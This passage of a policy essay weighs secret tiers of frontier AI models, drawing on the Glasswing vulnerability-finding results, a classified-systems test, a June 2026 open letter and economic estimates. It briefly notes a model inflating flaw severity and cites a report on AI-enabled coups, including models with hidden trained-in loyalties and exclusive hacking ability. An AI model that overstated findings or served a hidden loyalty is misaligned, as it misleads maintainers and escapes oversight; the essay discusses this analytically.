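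The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes because it used Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, which doesn't match the total on Anthropic's dashboard. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen compared the two and concluded that only part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up. He also noted that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone, so the real number of repairs is higher than either count.

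VulnCheck has a stronger argument about the quality of the reports. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but maintainers are stricter. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service and confirmed six, all as low severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Every false or exaggerated report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch.

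By November the list had more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates, up from two in September. Some may be flaws that Anthropic listed twice. But others are flaws that someone else found while Anthropic's report was pending, and maintainers had patched at least 18 before Anthropic reported them. If researchers with other tools can find the same flaws, attackers can too, and the lead is shorter than a comparison of models suggests.

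Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger, but timely patches could also explain the low number.

### Whether the lead was long enough

The lead was long enough for Mozilla, whose repairs took weeks, since no open-weight model had matched Mythos by July. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones, which would have left defenders no lead. But more detailed tests by the British and American governments in July still found open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking.

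The lead was almost certainly too short for open-source software. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At the autumn's rate of fixes, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed by then.

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and it shows attackers where the flaw is. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves less time between disclosure and exploitation. A browser can update itself within days, but the computer that controls a pump may have to wait for the next planned shutdown.

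A longer lead would help less than these numbers suggest, because Anthropic was short of people rather than time with the model. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Another six months of exclusive access would have added to that backlog. A government could get more vulnerabilities patched by funding reviewers and maintainers, without restricting any model.

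The same bottleneck weakens the defensive case for a permanent secret tier. Some people argue that defenders will be safe as long as they always have a better model than the attackers, and Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But finding flaws is no longer the slow part, so a model that finds them faster helps less. A better model would help more if it could also write patches that maintainers trusted, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to draft theirs.

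### Weaknesses in classified systems

The American government used the lead to test its own networks. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source.

An American official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together as part of Glasswing. Mythos found some flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

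The official's version is more likely to be accurate, because it is more specific and corrects an impression that Warner's remark left. It is still alarming. An attacker would first have to reach these networks, and many have no outside connection, but a spy or a careless contractor could provide a way in. Neither Warner nor the official said whether the agencies have repaired the flaws.

### What defenders outside government need to know

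Secrecy did no harm in this exercise because the agencies owned the systems, had staff with clearances, and could make the repairs without telling anyone. But most of the computers an attacker would want to reach belong to companies, hospitals and local utilities, whose staff have no clearances.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is supposed to advise those organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had no access to Mythos, although the NSA did. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. It was unclear why the agency lacked access, but it had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration. If the civilian agency was slow to get a publicly known, unclassified model, it would probably be slower to get a classified one.

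Some secrecy helps defenders. Software companies conventionally keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update first. This works because the secret covers only one flaw, it expires, and the person who has to write the patch knows it from the start.

Anthropic also lets outsiders check some of its claims later. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company hasn't changed them. An agency with a secret model could do the same. Publishing hashes would partly answer Schneier's complaint, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

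Classifying the model itself shortens Toner's buffer, which starts when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. If a government conceals a model for four months of a six-month lead, a water company has two months to prepare. The government could still pass on individual flaws, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5's results, but someone would have to clear each one for release. The company would also need to know why its ordinary two-month patching schedule had become dangerous, which is difficult to explain without revealing what the model can do.

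### The letter of June 2026

On 14 June, two days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Alex Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift its restrictions. SC Media reported that the letter soon had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security.

The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They thought the method that had alarmed officials only got Fable to review code for flaws, which programmers have to do anyway. They agreed with Anthropic that weaker models could do this too. They thought China's government probably had better models than the ones it had let companies publish. They accepted that officials could restrict models, but wanted them to use scientific evidence, follow a democratic process and restrict no more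 than necessary.

Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two explanations that were circulating besides the official reasons, which were the gap in Fable's safeguards and the fear of foreign military intelligence. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The other was Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. If either is true, the reason the security specialists argued against was not the main one.

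Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter contradicted itself. He argued that defenders lose little when Mythos disappears if other models are nearly as good, and that officials had a reason to worry about who was using it if it is much better. He added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because only about 200 organisations belonged to Glasswing. His objection is fair about Mythos, but Fable 5 was the version everyone else could have used. For ordinary code review, the letter's case seems right, since the restriction took a good tool from people who obey the rules while attackers could still use substitutes.

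### What the wider economy loses

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that a country gets most of the benefit of AI, including the defensive benefit, by spreading it widely. He cited Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread and holds that an economy gains from a general-purpose technology only when many different industries adopt it. Nobody knows in advance what such a technology is for, and customers find out by trying it. New companies built around AI may do things that existing ones cannot.

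Permanently delaying the public release of better models by six months could cost the United States roughly $150 billion a year, more than the intelligence agencies' budget. This assumes that better models add one percentage point a year to American output. If each gain arrives six months late, output is always half a percent lower than it would have been, and half a percent of an economy of about $30 trillion is $150 billion.

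The true loss is probably much smaller. If adoption is the slow part, as Ding argues, most companies are still learning to use last year's model and would not have put the newest one to work at once. A short delay therefore mainly affects the few customers who adopt new models first, such as software companies. A fixed ceiling on public models' capabilities, however, would eventually hold back everyone.

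### Less practice with safeguards

Ball also thinks developers can learn to build good safeguards only from large numbers of real users. The gap in Fable 5's safeguards that testers missed before launch partly supports him. But Anthropic repaired it while the model was offline, so one good report was enough. Wide use is probably more valuable for learning how often safeguards block harmless requests, because only ordinary customers make enough of those requests.

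Approved users get Mythos with fewer safeguards, so their work shows little about whether the full set would work. Developers could test safeguards on older public models, but a filter that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

Outside researchers would lose more than developers would. Garrity and Cornelißen could dispute Anthropic's figures because the company published them and the open-source projects are public, but they could not have done so with a classified model. Government specialists could still study the secret models, as British and American testers did with Mythos, but there are few of them, and they would be assessing their own government's programme. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, already saw this problem in the June restrictions, under which companies had to satisfy "standards devised in secret".

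### Customers who turn to Chinese models

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the June restrictions left foreign customers to choose between building on American models that Washington may switch off at any time and building on domestic or open-weight models, largely Chinese, that are slightly worse and carry risks of their own. He expects some countries to choose independence even if it means using a worse model, which would undermine the American policy of getting allies to depend on American technology.

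Some evidence suggests a shift to Chinese models, but it doesn't show that the restrictions caused it. Axios reported in late June that use of Chinese open-weight models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and that several of them were near the top of its rankings. It linked the surge to customers' efforts to spend less, and Chinese models would be cheap with or without a tiered regime.

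Defenders of a delay can reply that American models would still be the best on sale if the delay were shorter than China's lag. That should keep customers who care mostly about quality, but it won't reassure those who fear losing access. A company that has built its product on a model suffers more from a sudden withdrawal than from a late launch, so a published six-month delay might drive away fewer foreign customers than withdrawing Fable 5 without warning for 19 days.

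### Power in the hands of the few with access

Ball's most serious objection is that the best models would likely go to groups that already have power, including the federal government, and that the public could not see how those groups used them.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could help someone seize power. Today that takes the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The report lists three dangers: AI systems loyal to a leader rather than to the law, hidden loyalties that a developer trains into a model, and exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and strategic planning. Keeping the most capable models secret creates the third danger by design and makes the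 second harder to detect, because fewer people can inspect the models.

The usual reply is that companies already have such a lead in their undisclosed models, and no rule on public release changes that. Lawfare similarly criticizes the June restrictions, arguing that a policy focused on release overlooks some of the most serious risks, which may come from models that companies use internally. A secret tier might even help if it let officials see those models.

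By METR's measure, a company's lead of about two months makes its model only 1.4 times as capable as the best public model, while a year's lead would make it about seven times as capable. Companies also compete with one another and have no armies, whereas a government that held the only copy of the most capable model would have an army and no domestic rival.

A Forethought paper recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent bodies, so that none has sole access. In a tiered regime, that could mean giving Congress, the courts and outside auditors their own access to the secret models. Each would need secure computers and cleared staff, and each would increase the risk of the models being stolen.
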